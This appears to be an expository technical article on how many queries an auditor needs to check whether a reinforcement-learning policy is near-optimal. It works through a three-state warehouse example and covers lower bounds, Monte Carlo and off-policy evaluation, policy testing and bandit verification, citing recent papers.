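# How many queries it takes to audit a reinforcement-learning policy for near-optimality

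## What an auditor wants to know, and what it may query

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total future reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state of the environment. Robot controllers and game-playing programs are trained this way. An auditor checks a claim about a policy after training, usually without having seen the training, by making a limited number of queries to the policy or its environment. The query complexity of an audit is the number of queries the auditor needs to answer correctly with a stated probability.

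Suppose a supplier delivers a controller for a warehouse robot and claims that it is near-optimal, meaning that its return (the reward it collects) is within a stated margin ε of the best any controller could achieve in the same warehouse. The auditor can ask whether this claim is true, which is the value question. The auditor can also ask which controller the supplier delivered, which is the identity question. Several controllers may earn almost the same return while only one of them drives through the aisle where people work, and the auditor cannot tell from the return which one was delivered.

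The two questions can take different numbers of queries to answer. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) proves lower bounds only for the identity question. In its hard example, every policy earns the maximum return, so there is no need to check return, but identifying the deployed policy takes a long search. In the small warehouse example below, one query to the controller identifies the policy, but whether that policy is near-optimal depends on facts about the warehouse that querying the controller cannot reveal.

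### A warehouse with three states

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states) and, for each state and action, a reward and a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action.

A robot moves among three states: a dock, a left aisle and a right aisle. It starts at the dock, where it can go left or right. In an aisle, it can wait or return to the dock with a parcel. Returning earns a reward of 0.8 from the left aisle and 0.78 from the right. All other actions earn 0.

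A discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.35 at ten steps and 0.005 at fifty. The effective horizon H = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here, is roughly the number of steps that matter. Many theorems assume episodes of exactly H steps instead of a discount. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use this setting and remark that the core ideas are largely the same with or without a discount.

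The value, or return, of a policy π is its expected discounted reward:

V(π) = (1 − γ) × E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The factor (1 − γ) keeps the value between 0 and 1 when each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the warehouse figures use that scale. Other authors drop the factor, so their values run from 0 to H. This matters when comparing query counts. When H is 10, an ε of 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale is the same accuracy as an ε of 0.1 on the 0-to-H scale, so a formula proportional to 1/ε² gives a figure a hundred times smaller on the 0-to-H scale.

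V* is the highest value any policy can reach in the environment. A policy π is near-optimal, or ε-optimal, if V* − V(π) is at most ε.

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends on each state-action pair:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × Pr(the robot is in s and takes a at step t)

For the policy "go left, then return", the robot stands at the dock at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and in the left aisle at the steps between. Hence

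d(dock, go left) = 0.1 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.1/0.19 ≈ 0.526

d(left aisle, return) = 0.9 × 0.526 ≈ 0.474

All other pairs have a share of zero, and the two shares add up to 1. The value is the sum of each share times its reward, 0.474 × 0.8 ≈ 0.379. This is V*, because a trip takes two steps and no trip has a reward above 0.8. The mirror-image policy, "go right, then return", has value 0.474 × 0.78 ≈ 0.369. With ε = 0.01, both policies are near-optimal.

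With two actions in each of three states, there are eight deterministic policies. Four of them wait forever in the aisle they reach and earn nothing. The other four are near-optimal but produce only two occupancy measures, because a policy that always goes left can prescribe either action in the right aisle without changing its occupancy measure. Foster and Rakhlin note that, for optimal policies in general, behaviour in a state they never reach does not matter.

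The literature compares policies using two measures of the difference between probability distributions. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities, which equals the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. Between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, it is 0.1. Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first distribution's probabilities to the second's. For the same two coins, it is about 0.020 with natural logarithms. The occupancy measures of the go-left and go-right policies have no state-action pair in common, so the total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum, although the policies' values differ by less than 0.01.

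In Shihab and colleagues' version of the identity question, the auditor starts with an audited class, the set of policies that the supplier may have deployed. The auditor must then name an occupancy measure that, with probability at least 2/3, is within total variation distance 1/H of the true one. Because the auditor has to identify only the occupancy measure and not the policy itself, it does not have to establish what the controller would do in states that the controller never reaches.

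### Queries to the environment and queries to the policy

An environment query returns the warehouse's next state and the reward. A policy query returns the action the controller chooses at a given state. Both types of query come in several strengths.

| Access | Source of the answer | What the auditor supplies | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | environment | a policy to execute | one trajectory of states, actions and rewards |
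| Generative model | environment | any state and any action | a reward and one random next state |
| Local simulator | environment | a state already visited, and an action | a reward and one random next state |
| Logs only | stored records | nothing | transitions from somebody's earlier runs |
| Exact policy query | policy | a state | the probability of every action there |
| Sampled policy query | policy | a state | one action, drawn from those probabilities |

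*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the generative model to work by Kearns and Singh in 1999. It lets the auditor query a state without first having to reach it. Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, calls it the most favourable model of data collection. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that H calls to a generative model can reproduce one full run, so a lower bound of N calls implies a lower bound of N/H runs for an auditor who can only observe full runs.

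Real simulators usually offer something in between. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) notes that random access to any state is used mainly by theorists, whereas programmers can get local access from most simulators by saving a checkpoint and returning to it. According to Szepesvari (2024), the number of queries needed to find a good action is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon with random access, but exponential in the horizon with local access when the number of states is unlimited.

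In the warehouse, whether the auditor can answer the value question depends on the kind of access it has. Suppose the auditor does not know the reward for a parcel from the right aisle, and the true reward is 1 rather than 0.78. V* is then 0.474, and the go-left controller falls 0.095 short, more than nine times the permitted margin. The delivered controller never enters the right aisle, so running it cannot reveal the shortfall, however many times the auditor does so. To detect it, the auditor has to run another policy or query a generative model about the right aisle. An auditor with only logs can do neither, because, as Jamieson stresses, whoever collected the data has already fixed how often each state-action pair appears. Logs from a go-left controller contain no data on the right aisle.

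At the other extreme, an auditor who knows all the rewards and transition probabilities can compute V* by working backwards from the last step (dynamic programming), so it needs to query only the policy, not the environment. If the auditor also assumes that the go-left and go-right policies are the only candidates, it can identify the controller with one exact query at the dock.

Exact queries provide more information than sampled ones, since an auditor who has the full list of probabilities can draw an action from it without another query. Shihab and colleagues use this to extend lower bounds for exact queries to sampled ones. Replacing exact queries with samples can take many more queries. For example, if a controller goes left with probability either 0.5 or 0.6, an auditor can find out which with one exact query, but needs about 270 sampled actions to reduce the chance of error to 5 per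 cent whichever probability is correct, by the usual normal approximation. For language models, whose "actions" are the next words or word fragments, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) gives conditions under which samples can substitute for approximate probabilities. The overhead grows polynomially with the size of the vocabulary and with 1/ε, but exponentially with a bound on the model's raw scores, because large scores allow some words to be very rare.

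A full run of the delivered controller also yields one sampled policy query for each state it visits, but the auditor cannot choose those states. To query the controller at a rare state, the auditor must be able to present that state to it. This is easy when the controller is a file on a computer, but may be impossible when it receives its input through the sensors of a working robot.

### What a lower bound asserts

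Proving an upper bound on query complexity takes only one auditor that works, while proving a lower bound, as Foster and Rakhlin put it, requires reasoning about every algorithm at once. A lower bound usually means that, for every auditor that makes fewer than n queries, the class under study contains at least one environment and policy on which that auditor is wrong with probability greater than δ. Because the bound is on queries rather than computing time, faster hardware does not change it. It is also a worst-case bound, so most members of the class may still be easy to audit.

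The choice of success probability is largely conventional. If an auditor answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 2/3, taking the majority vote of 47 independent repetitions reduces the chance of error to below 1 per cent.

A lower bound must hold for every method, so the failure of one method does not establish it. The standard example, also used by Foster and Rakhlin, is the "combination lock", a chain of H states with a reward only at the last. At each state, one action leads onward and the other ends the run. A learner who picks actions at random succeeds about once in 2^H runs, or about once in a million when H = 20. A learner who remembers which action ended each failed run succeeds by run 21 at the latest, because every failure reveals the right action at one more state. The 2^H figure therefore applies to learners that do not adapt, and Foster and Rakhlin give adaptive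 methods that need a number of runs polynomial in H and the numbers of states and actions.

Assumptions about the class can also greatly reduce the number of queries needed. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) proves that two queries suffice to test whether an agent's values agree with a reference reward up to ε, across all environments with the same states and the same reward function. The auditor designs two test environments, and each query returns the agent's entire optimal policy in one of them. The theorem also assumes that the agent is rational, meaning that it acts optimally for whatever it values, which few auditors of a trained network could vouch for.

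An auditor may make random choices, which complicates proofs about all auditors. A simple game shows why, and how to deal with it. One of ten drawers holds a coin, and a searcher may open three drawers before naming one. A searcher with a fixed rule, such as opening drawers 1 to 3 and naming drawer 4 if they are empty, succeeds for four positions of the coin and fails for the other six. Every fixed rule fails for some position, so its worst-case probability of success is zero. A searcher who first puts the drawers in random order succeeds with probability 0.4 wherever the coin is. Could another random rule do better than 0.4 for every position?

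It could not, and the reason is a principle that Andrew Yao published in 1977. The searcher can toss all the coins before starting, so a random rule amounts to a random choice among fixed rules. Suppose such a rule succeeded with probability above 0.4 for every position of the coin. It would then also exceed 0.4 on average over a coin placed uniformly at random, and at least one of the fixed rules in the mixture would have to do at least as well as that average. But no fixed rule succeeds for more than four positions out of ten. In general:

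worst-case success of a random rule ≤ its average success under any prior ≤ average success of the best fixed rule under that prior

Bounding the best deterministic auditor against one convenient prior over the possible policies is therefore enough to bound every randomized auditor. Shihab and colleagues do this with a deployed policy drawn uniformly from M candidates. The drawers correspond to states, and the coin to the place where the deployed policy departs from its usual behaviour.

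### Exponential in what

Calling a query count exponential means little without stating which quantity is in the exponent. A count of 2²⁰ queries, for example, is exponential in whatever the 20 stands for. In work on policies, this is usually one of three quantities.

The number of queries can grow exponentially with the horizon, as it does for random guessing on the combination lock or planning with a local simulator. It can also grow exponentially with the length of the state description. Jamieson shows that finding a near-optimal policy with a generative model takes about |S||A|H³/ε² calls, with upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and values range from 0 to H. The number of calls is linear in the number of states, but a robot with 30 on-off sensors has 2³⁰ states, about a billion, so the bound is exponential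 in the number of sensors.

The parameter in the 2026 preprint is the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. In its hard example, there are M candidates and the preprint's capacity is log₂ M. An auditor who has to rule out the candidates one at a time makes about M queries, which is exponential in the capacity but only linear in the horizon, since H = 16M. For M = 1,024, that is roughly a thousand queries in an environment with nearly 17 million states. "Exponentially hard" correctly describes this result, but a reader who took the exponent to be the horizon or the number of sensors would expect the audit to need far more queries.

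### Two senses of "conditional"

A policy query returns a conditional distribution, which gives the probability of each action in a given state. In "conditional lower bound", the word means that the bound holds only under a stated hypothesis. Shihab and colleagues call their main result conditional in this second sense, because it assumes that a query at any one state can single out only a few candidates. Without that hypothesis, it may still take few queries to tell apart a huge number of near-optimal policies.

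Conditional queries are also used in a neighbouring field, distribution testing. *On the Power of Conditional Samples in Distribution Testing* (Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues, 2012) and *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (Canonne, Ron and Servedio, 2012) study an oracle that takes a subset of the possible outcomes and returns a random outcome from it. The closest use of this idea to a policy audit concerns language models. A language model is a policy if one treats the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or word fragment) as the action. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far apart two served models are over texts of n tokens, with at most K possible tokens at each step. This takes on the order of n/ε² queries with exact probabilities. With samples, the paper's method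 takes about n²K/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. For n = 1,000, K = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is a hundred thousand queries with exact probabilities and two billion with samples, although the paper's lower bound for samples is smaller by a factor of about n, so a better method may exist. A small distance would limit any difference in average score between the two models, which helps an auditor who already trusts one of them. Nobody appears to have used conditional-sampling oracles to check whether a reinforcement-learning policy is near-optimal in its environment.

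## Measuring a policy's return from runs and from logs

The simplest way to estimate a policy's expected return is to run it many times and average the returns, a method called Monte Carlo evaluation. Values in this section lie between 0 and 1 unless otherwise stated.

Each run yields a return between 0 and 1, and its expected value is V(π). Hoeffding's inequality is a standard bound on how far the average of n independent, bounded numbers strays from its expected value. Here it gives

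Pr(|average − V(π)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives the number of runs that is always enough:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = δ = 0.05, this is 3.69/0.005, or 738 runs. Reducing ε increases the number of runs much more than reducing δ does. The warehouse margin of ε = 0.01 takes 18,445 runs at the same δ, whereas cutting the chance of error a hundredfold, to δ = 0.0005, takes only 1,659 runs at the original ε.

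The number of states does not appear in the formula, because the argument uses only the independence of the runs and the range of the returns. For the robot with 30 on-off sensors, 738 runs are still enough, although they leave nearly all of its states unvisited. States that the policy rarely reaches can have little effect on its average return. However, the count that Jamieson gives for finding a good policy is proportional to the number of states.

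The figure of 738 is also a worst case over all distributions of returns. Nothing in the three-state warehouse is random, so every run of the go-left controller returns the same 0.379. An auditor who knows this needs only one run.

A discounted run never ends, so the auditor has to stop it after some number of steps T. The rewards lost are worth at most γᵀ. With γ = 0.9 and T = 50, the loss is at most about 0.005. That leaves 0.045 of a 0.05 margin for sampling error, so the auditor needs 918 runs instead of 738, or 45,900 environment steps in total. In general, T = H ln(1/η) steps keep the loss below η, so the length of each run grows roughly in proportion to the effective horizon H.

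Random stopping takes fewer steps. After each step, the auditor ends the run with probability 1 − γ and records only the last reward. The run ends at step t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, which is the weight on the reward at step t in the definition of V(π). The recorded reward therefore has expected value V(π), with no truncation error. The auditor again needs 738 runs, but their average length is H = 10 steps, so the total is about 7,380 steps.

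### Testing a value against a threshold

Often the auditor only needs to know whether a policy's value is above a threshold. For example, a customer who knows what their current controller earns may want to know whether a replacement earns more. In *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes*, Ariu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how many samples this decision takes. Their auditor knows the policy, the rewards and the starting distribution, but not the transition probabilities. It queries a generative model and fixes in advance the proportion ω(s, a) of queries that go to each state-action pair, but it may stop as soon as it has enough evidence. Its answer must be correct with probability at least 1 − δ in every environment where the policy's value differs from the threshold.

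A case with a single unknown transition shows where the cost comes from. Suppose a controller tries once to pick up a parcel and earns 1 if it succeeds. Its value is its success probability, which is 0.60, and the threshold is 0.55. The auditor has to rule out every environment in which the answer would be "no", and the hardest one to rule out has a success probability of 0.55 (or a hair less). Each attempt contributes, on average, an amount of evidence equal to the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two:

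0.60 ln(0.60/0.55) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.45) ≈ 0.0051

The auditor needs total evidence of ln(1/δ), or 3.00 for δ = 0.05, which takes about 590 attempts. If the true success probability were 0.56, it would take about 14,800 attempts.

The general bound has the same form. As δ goes to zero, the expected number of samples is at least

log(1/δ) × T*, where 1/T* = min over q of Σ ω(s, a) × KL(p(·|s, a), q(·|s, a))

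Here p stands for the true transition probabilities, and q ranges over the confusing environments, meaning those in which the opposite answer is correct. The characteristic time T* is long when some confusing environment closely resembles the true one at the state-action pairs that the auditor samples most.

At δ = 0.05, the limiting formula is only approximate. The inequality from which Ariu and colleagues derive it shows that at least 520 attempts are needed in the parcel example, slightly below the formula's 590. Their stopping rule requires ln(1/δ) + 1 + ln(1 + n) of evidence after n attempts at a single transition with two outcomes, and typical data reach that level only after about 2,300 attempts. The extra evidence protects an auditor who checks the data after every sample from stopping on a lucky streak. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision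 Processes* (2026) obtains a similar protection for one transition by running a likelihood-ratio test against each possible probability and keeping those that no test has rejected. The relative gap between the stopping rule and the limiting formula narrows as δ shrinks. At δ = 10⁻¹⁵, the rule needs about 8,760 attempts and the formula gives 6,780.

### Why the nearest confusing environment is hard to find

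With one transition, the nearest confusing environment lies at the threshold. With several transitions, the auditor has to search for it, which is difficult because the set of confusing environments need not be convex, so a mixture of two members may fall outside the set. Ariu and colleagues show this with three states and a policy that takes the same action in each. The reward is −0.88 in state 1 and 0.12 in states 2 and 3, the threshold is zero, γ is 0.9, and the run starts in each state with equal probability. State 3 always leads back to itself. Values are discounted sums without the factor (1 − γ).

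| Environment | From state 1 | From state 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | to 2 | stays in 2 | 0.87 |
| B | to 2 or 3, equally likely | to 1 | 0.13 |
| Average of A and B | to 2 (75%) or 3 (25%) | to 1 or stays, equally likely | −0.15 |

Environments A and B both have values above the threshold, but their average has a value below it. In A, a run that leaves the low-reward state 1 never returns. In B, it can return, but half of all departures lead to state 3, which never leads back to state 1. The average has a lower value than either because state 2 always leads back to state 1 eventually, and only a quarter of departures from state 1 reach state 3. If the average is the true environment, then A and B are both confusing, but the average, which lies between them, is not.

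A local search over such a set can settle on a confusing environment that is not the nearest. The auditor would then overestimate the distance to the nearest one and might stop too early. Earlier methods replaced the set with a convex approximation, which is safe but requires more samples than necessary.

Ariu and colleagues avoid this by swapping the goal and the constraint. They limit the divergence from the estimated environment and look for the environment within that limit that moves the value furthest towards the other side of the threshold. If this worst case leaves the answer unchanged, the auditor can stop. The environments within the limit form a convex set, although the value is still not a convex function of the transition probabilities. Finding the worst case becomes a reinforcement-learning problem in a "reversed MDP", whose states are the state-action pairs of the original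 and whose actions are next states. An adversary chooses each next state, and the audited policy, which is fixed, responds with an action as an environment would. Policy gradient, a standard training method that changes probabilities in small steps, can improve the adversary's policy. The full algorithm, PTST, divides the permitted divergence among the state-action pairs, solves the problem for each division and searches for the worst one. Its expected number of samples approaches T* log(1/δ) as δ goes to zero, matching the lower bound.

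The experiments used three environments, with two, three and five states and as many actions as states, and δ between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻². PTST stopped earlier on average than the baseline in every environment and at every δ. Ariu and colleagues adapted the baseline from the algorithm in *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes* (2020), which looks for the best policy, by adding a second policy whose value equals the threshold. This put the baseline at a disadvantage, because its stopping rule did not use the fact that this value was known. They also tested PTST only in a simplified version that the proofs do not cover.

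The more serious limitation for an auditor is that the stopping rule requires more evidence in larger environments. The required evidence is log(1/δ) plus a term that is never smaller than (|S| − 1) × |S| × |A|. With five states and five actions, that term is at least 100, while log(1/δ) is 3 at δ = 0.05 and only 35 at δ = 10⁻¹⁵. At ordinary confidence levels, the second term therefore accounts for most of the required evidence. An auditor with a generative model can instead simulate runs of the policy. If the policy's value is more than 0.05 from the threshold on the 0-to-1 scale, the 7,380 or so calls computed above are enough to tell which side it is on at δ = 0.05, however many states there are. PTST's advantage is therefore clearest when the environment is small and the permitted chance of error is tiny.

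Auditors who can only observe full runs cannot use a generative model. In *Adaptive Joint Testing of Policies in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Wang and Ariu test several policies at once from a single continuous run, choosing actions as the data come in. Their algorithm comes arbitrarily close to the corresponding lower bound as δ goes to zero, under a condition that ensures the run keeps returning to the states the algorithm needs.

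### Measuring only the difference between two policies

A supplier who updates a controller usually changes its behaviour in only a few states. Suppose the old and new versions act differently only in states that 2 per cent of runs reach. If the simulator lets the auditor fix the random seed, the auditor can run both versions on the same seeds, and at least 98 per cent of the pairs will have identical returns. The variance of the difference is then at most 0.02, compared with up to 0.5 for independent runs. By the usual normal approximation, estimating the difference to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 770 pairs of runs instead of up to 19,200.

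Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, ask how far this idea goes when the auditor can only play episodes in an unknown environment. In their example, the first step leads to either a common state or one of two rare states, which are reached with probability at most 3ε. The two policies differ only in the rare states. Estimating each policy's value separately takes on the order of 1/ε² episodes, while the standard measure of the number of episodes needed to estimate the difference is at most 15 for any ε. At ε = 0.01, these figures are 10,000 and 15, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

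The figure of 15 is too low. One policy acts well in the first rare state and the other acts well in the second, so which earns more depends on how often the process reaches each state. The auditor has to learn these frequencies by watching the first step, where the policies behave identically. Narang and colleagues prove that any reliable method needs at least (1/ε) ln(1/(2.4δ)) episodes in this example, which is 212 for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

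Their algorithm learns how often one reference policy visits each state and then estimates only how the other policies deviate from it. In the example, this accounts for the unavoidable 1/ε term. The guarantee also contains a term proportional to 1/ε^(5/3), which is larger than 1/ε when ε is small, so the proven number of samples lies between the lower bound and the number needed to estimate each policy separately. An auditor would naturally use the old controller as the reference policy, and its state visits may already be on record.

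### Audits from logs

Sometimes the auditor cannot run the controller, for example because a bad run could injure someone. The auditor may still have logs from another controller. Estimating one policy's value from data that another policy generated is called off-policy evaluation.

The classical method reweights the logged runs. If the logging policy is μ, a run gets the weight

w = [π(a₀|s₀)/μ(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T)/μ(a_T|s_T)]

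and the average of weight times return has the correct expected value, provided μ sometimes takes every action that π takes. The auditor can compute the weights with one exact policy query for each logged state, if the logs also record the probabilities under μ.

This estimate can fail on long runs because the factors multiply. Suppose the warehouse logs come from a controller that tosses a fair coin for every choice, and the audited controller always goes left and returns. Each factor is then 2 if the logged action matches and 0 if it does not. A 50-step run matches throughout with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵, and then has a weight of 2⁵⁰. In practice every logged run gets a weight of zero, so the estimate is zero.

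The same problem arises when the two policies are similar, but it takes longer runs to appear. If the audited policy goes left with probability 0.6 wherever the logging policy goes left with probability 0.5, the average squared factor is 1.04 per step. This compounds to about 50 over 100 steps and about 300 million over 500 steps. The number of logged runs needed for a given precision can grow at the same rate. This exponential growth is known as the curse of horizon.

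Occupancy measures offer a way round it. The value of a policy is the sum over state-action pairs of occupancy times reward, so

V(π) = Σ d_μ(s, a) × [d_π(s, a)/d_μ(s, a)] × r(s, a)

Each logged transition now has a single ratio as its weight, instead of a product of ratios over the steps before it. The two pairs that the go-left controller uses have occupancies of 0.190 and 0.155 in the coin-tossing logs, and 0.526 and 0.474 under the audited policy. The ratios are 2.8 and 3.1, and both tend to 3 as the horizon grows. If the auditor knew these ratios and the logged transitions were independent draws from the logging occupancy measure, Hoeffding's inequality would give a sample size of about 6,900 transitions for ε = δ = 0.05.

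The method works only if the logs cover every state-action pair that the audited policy uses. If a pair is missing, its ratio is infinite and reweighting cannot correct for the gap. The auditor also has to estimate the ratios, because it does not know how often the audited policy would visit each state. This is easy with three states, but with a billion it requires an assumption about how the states resemble one another.

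### What linear features do not fix

The most studied assumption of this kind is that a policy's action-value is a weighted sum of known features. The action-value is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and then following the policy. Each state-action pair has d features, which are known numbers, and the d weights are unknown but the same for every pair. The number of unknowns therefore doesn't depend on the number of states, so one might expect a number of samples polynomial in d to suffice.

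*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020), by Wang, Foster and Kakade, proves that evaluating a policy from logs can take a number of samples exponential in the horizon, even if the action-values of every policy are linear in the features and the logs cover all feature directions well. *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021), by Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett, gives a lower bound on the number of samples for discounted problems. The bound is exponential in the number of features d whenever dγ² > 1, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, two features meet this condition, although the bound becomes large only with many more.

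A short calculation suggests where the condition dγ² > 1 comes from. Suppose the logs cover d state-action pairs, each with a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, and the estimated value of each is off by e. A new state whose features all equal 1/√d has a feature vector of the same length, but the d errors can add up to √d × e. If the logged actions lead to such states, working back one step leaves an error of up to γ√d × e. When γ√d > 1, or equivalently dγ² > 1, the error can grow with every further step. Good coverage of the features does not prevent this, because the audited policy may spend its time in states whose values can only be extrapolated from the logs.

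Chen and colleagues also show that logs are enough when the shift between the logged distribution and the one the audited policy induces is small. Their algorithm then needs a number of samples polynomial in d and 1/ε. This condition is the same kind of remedy as the bounded occupancy ratios above.

Better data collection is not enough if the auditor has to choose all its queries in advance. Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023), in *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning*, recount a 2021 result by Zanette, who proved that no method can evaluate a policy from a single batch of polynomially many queries in d, even with the best possible dataset. Zanette's result holds although every query in his model returns the exact reward and the full distribution over next states. But if the auditor can choose a second batch after seeing the answers to the first, d + 1 queries in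 total are enough to solve his hard environments completely.

Johnson and colleagues showed that a second batch does not always help that much. For discount factors above about 0.87, they construct environments in which any method with polynomially many queries needs a number of batches that grows at least as fast as log log d, where d is the number of features. In these environments, the auditor learns nothing from each batch about a whole subspace of feature directions. The growth is so slow (for a million features, log log d is between 2 and 5, depending on the base) that the bound is not a practical obstacle for an auditor who can run a few dozen rounds. But it does rule out any fixed number of batches that works for every d. Whether the true requirement is much higher remains open.

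In both Zanette's model and that of Johnson and colleagues, the method collects its data before it receives the policy to evaluate. During collection, it has access to the policy's choices only at the states its queries reach. The exponential bounds therefore apply to auditors who must rely on data that someone gathered without the audited policy in mind. An auditor who can run the policy needs only 738 runs to estimate its value to within 0.05, whatever the features are.

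### Which threshold to test against

All of these methods measure the value of one policy. To show that the policy is near-optimal, the auditor has to compare that value with V* − ε, which requires knowing V* or a good upper bound on it. Runs of the warehouse's go-left controller cannot provide either, because they are the same whatever the reward in the right aisle.

An upper bound on V* can be used instead of V* itself if it is tight enough. For example, knowing that no parcel gives a reward above 1 and that a trip takes two steps is enough to show, without any queries, that V* is at most 0.474. The go-left controller's return of 0.379 is well below that bound, and only data on actions the controller does not take can show whether V* is also well above 0.379. The amount of such data needed can depend on the number of states, unlike the 738 runs.

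## Showing that no other policy does much better

A policy π is near-optimal exactly when

V(π′) ≤ V(π) + ε for every policy π′

The claim that a delivered policy π is near-optimal concerns every alternative policy as well as π itself. Running π gives the auditor a lower bound L on V(π), but certifying the claim also requires an upper bound U on the optimal value V*, with U − L at most ε. Values in this section lie between 0 and 1 unless otherwise stated.

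Dann, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Certificates*, make the same distinction for learning algorithms. A return certificate is an interval that contains the policy's expected return, and an optimality certificate is a limit on how far that return falls short of the best. They point out that getting the optimality certificate by evaluating every policy would take exponentially many evaluations. With two actions in each of 30 states, for example, there are about a billion deterministic policies. But excluding alternatives already takes many queries in an environment with a single state.

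### One better action among a thousand

Suppose the problem is a K-armed bandit, with one state, one step and K actions that each earn a reward of 0 or 1. The delivered policy always takes action 1, which earns 1 with probability 1/2. Either all the other actions also earn 1 with probability 1/2, so the policy is optimal, or one hidden action earns 1 with probability 1/2 + 2ε, so the policy falls short by twice the permitted margin. The auditor has to tell which is true, with an error probability of at most δ in either case.

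The proof that this takes order K/ε² samples uses a method named after the statistician Lucien Le Cam, which compares two possible worlds at a time. Pick any action j other than action 1. Let P₀ be the distribution of everything the auditor observes if no action is better, and Pⱼ the distribution if action j is better. A reliable auditor answers "near-optimal" with probability at least 1 − δ under P₀ and at most δ under Pⱼ. The total variation distance between P₀ and Pⱼ must therefore be at least 1 − 2δ. Pinsker's inequality, which limits total variation distance to √(KL/2), then gives

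KL(P₀, Pⱼ) ≥ 2(1 − 2δ)²

The two worlds differ only in the rewards from action j. Each sample of that action adds −½ ln(1 − 16ε²) to the divergence, which is about 8ε² when ε is small, and samples of other actions add nothing. If Nⱼ is the number of times the auditor samples action j, then approximately

E₀[Nⱼ] ≥ (1 − 2δ)² / (4ε²)

This is true for each of the K − 1 actions that might be the hidden one, so the total is at least

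(K − 1)(1 − 2δ)² / (4ε²)

The argument allows the auditor to choose each sample in light of earlier results, so adaptive methods cannot avoid the bound.

For K = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, K/ε² is 400,000, while measuring the policy's return takes 738 runs. K/ε² leaves out a constant factor, which is below 1 here. At δ = 0.05, the argument above gives about 79 samples per action. Using a sharper inequality than Pinsker's raises this to 130, or 130,000 in total.

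An auditor can come close to that figure. For each alternative action, it tracks the ratio of the likelihood of the observed rewards under a success probability of 1/2 + 2ε to their likelihood under 1/2. It drops the action if the ratio falls to δ, and rejects the supplier's claim if the ratio reaches K/δ. The probability of each kind of error stays below δ. If no action is better, the auditor needs about 150 samples per alternative on average, or 150,000 in total, which is still about 200 times as many as it needs to measure the return.

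*Estimating Optimal Policy Value in General Linear Contextual Bandits* (Lee, Kong and colleagues, 2023) proves that any method that estimates V* to within ε with probability 2/3 needs order K/ε² samples, so estimating V* is no easier in this problem than finding a near-best action. The proof starts with normally distributed rewards whose mean is ε for one action and zero for the rest. It then raises the mean of the least-sampled of the other actions to 4ε. An accurate estimate must lie between 0 and 2ε before the change and between 3ε and 5ε after it, so it would distinguish the two cases.

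The supplier may have found its policy with far fewer samples than the auditor will need to verify it. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson (2019), in *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms*, distinguish finding a good action from verifying that it is good. If m of the K actions are within ε of the best, a random selection of about K/m actions is likely to include one of them. Verification requires at least one sample of every action, because any unsampled action might be far better. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson simulated this with 9,061 captions from a *New Yorker* contest, which readers had rated funny or not. LUCB, an algorithm that certifies its choice and whose sample count is close to the theoretical minimum, needed several million samples to certify a caption as within about 0.32 of the best. Over a wide range of ε, their own algorithm, which doesn't certify its choice, settled on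 good captions several orders of magnitude sooner than LUCB did.

### Estimating V* without finding the best policy

The K/ε² bound depends on the actions being unrelated to each other. If they share some structure, estimating V* can take fewer queries than learning a good policy.

The known examples are contextual bandits, in which the environment presents a random context (such as a customer's profile), the policy chooses one action, and the episode ends with a reward. In the linear version, an action's expected reward is a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights. *Sublinear Optimal Policy Value Estimation in Contextual Bandits* (Kong, Brunskill and Valiant, 2019) gives a method for estimating V* from order K√d/ε² samples when the features are normally distributed and each action has its own weights. Learning a good policy takes order d/ε² samples.

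A case with two actions shows how this is possible. Suppose the features are normally distributed and each action's expected reward averages zero over contexts. The difference between the two expected rewards is then normally distributed with mean zero and some standard deviation s. The best policy takes the better action in each context. Its value is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s, so the auditor only needs to estimate s, not every weight. It can split the data in half, estimate the weights from each half, and combine the two estimates in a product whose expected value is s². Each set of weights may be very inaccurate, but the errors in the two halves are independent and largely cancel. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, √d/ε² is 40,000 while d/ε² is 4 million, leaving out constants.

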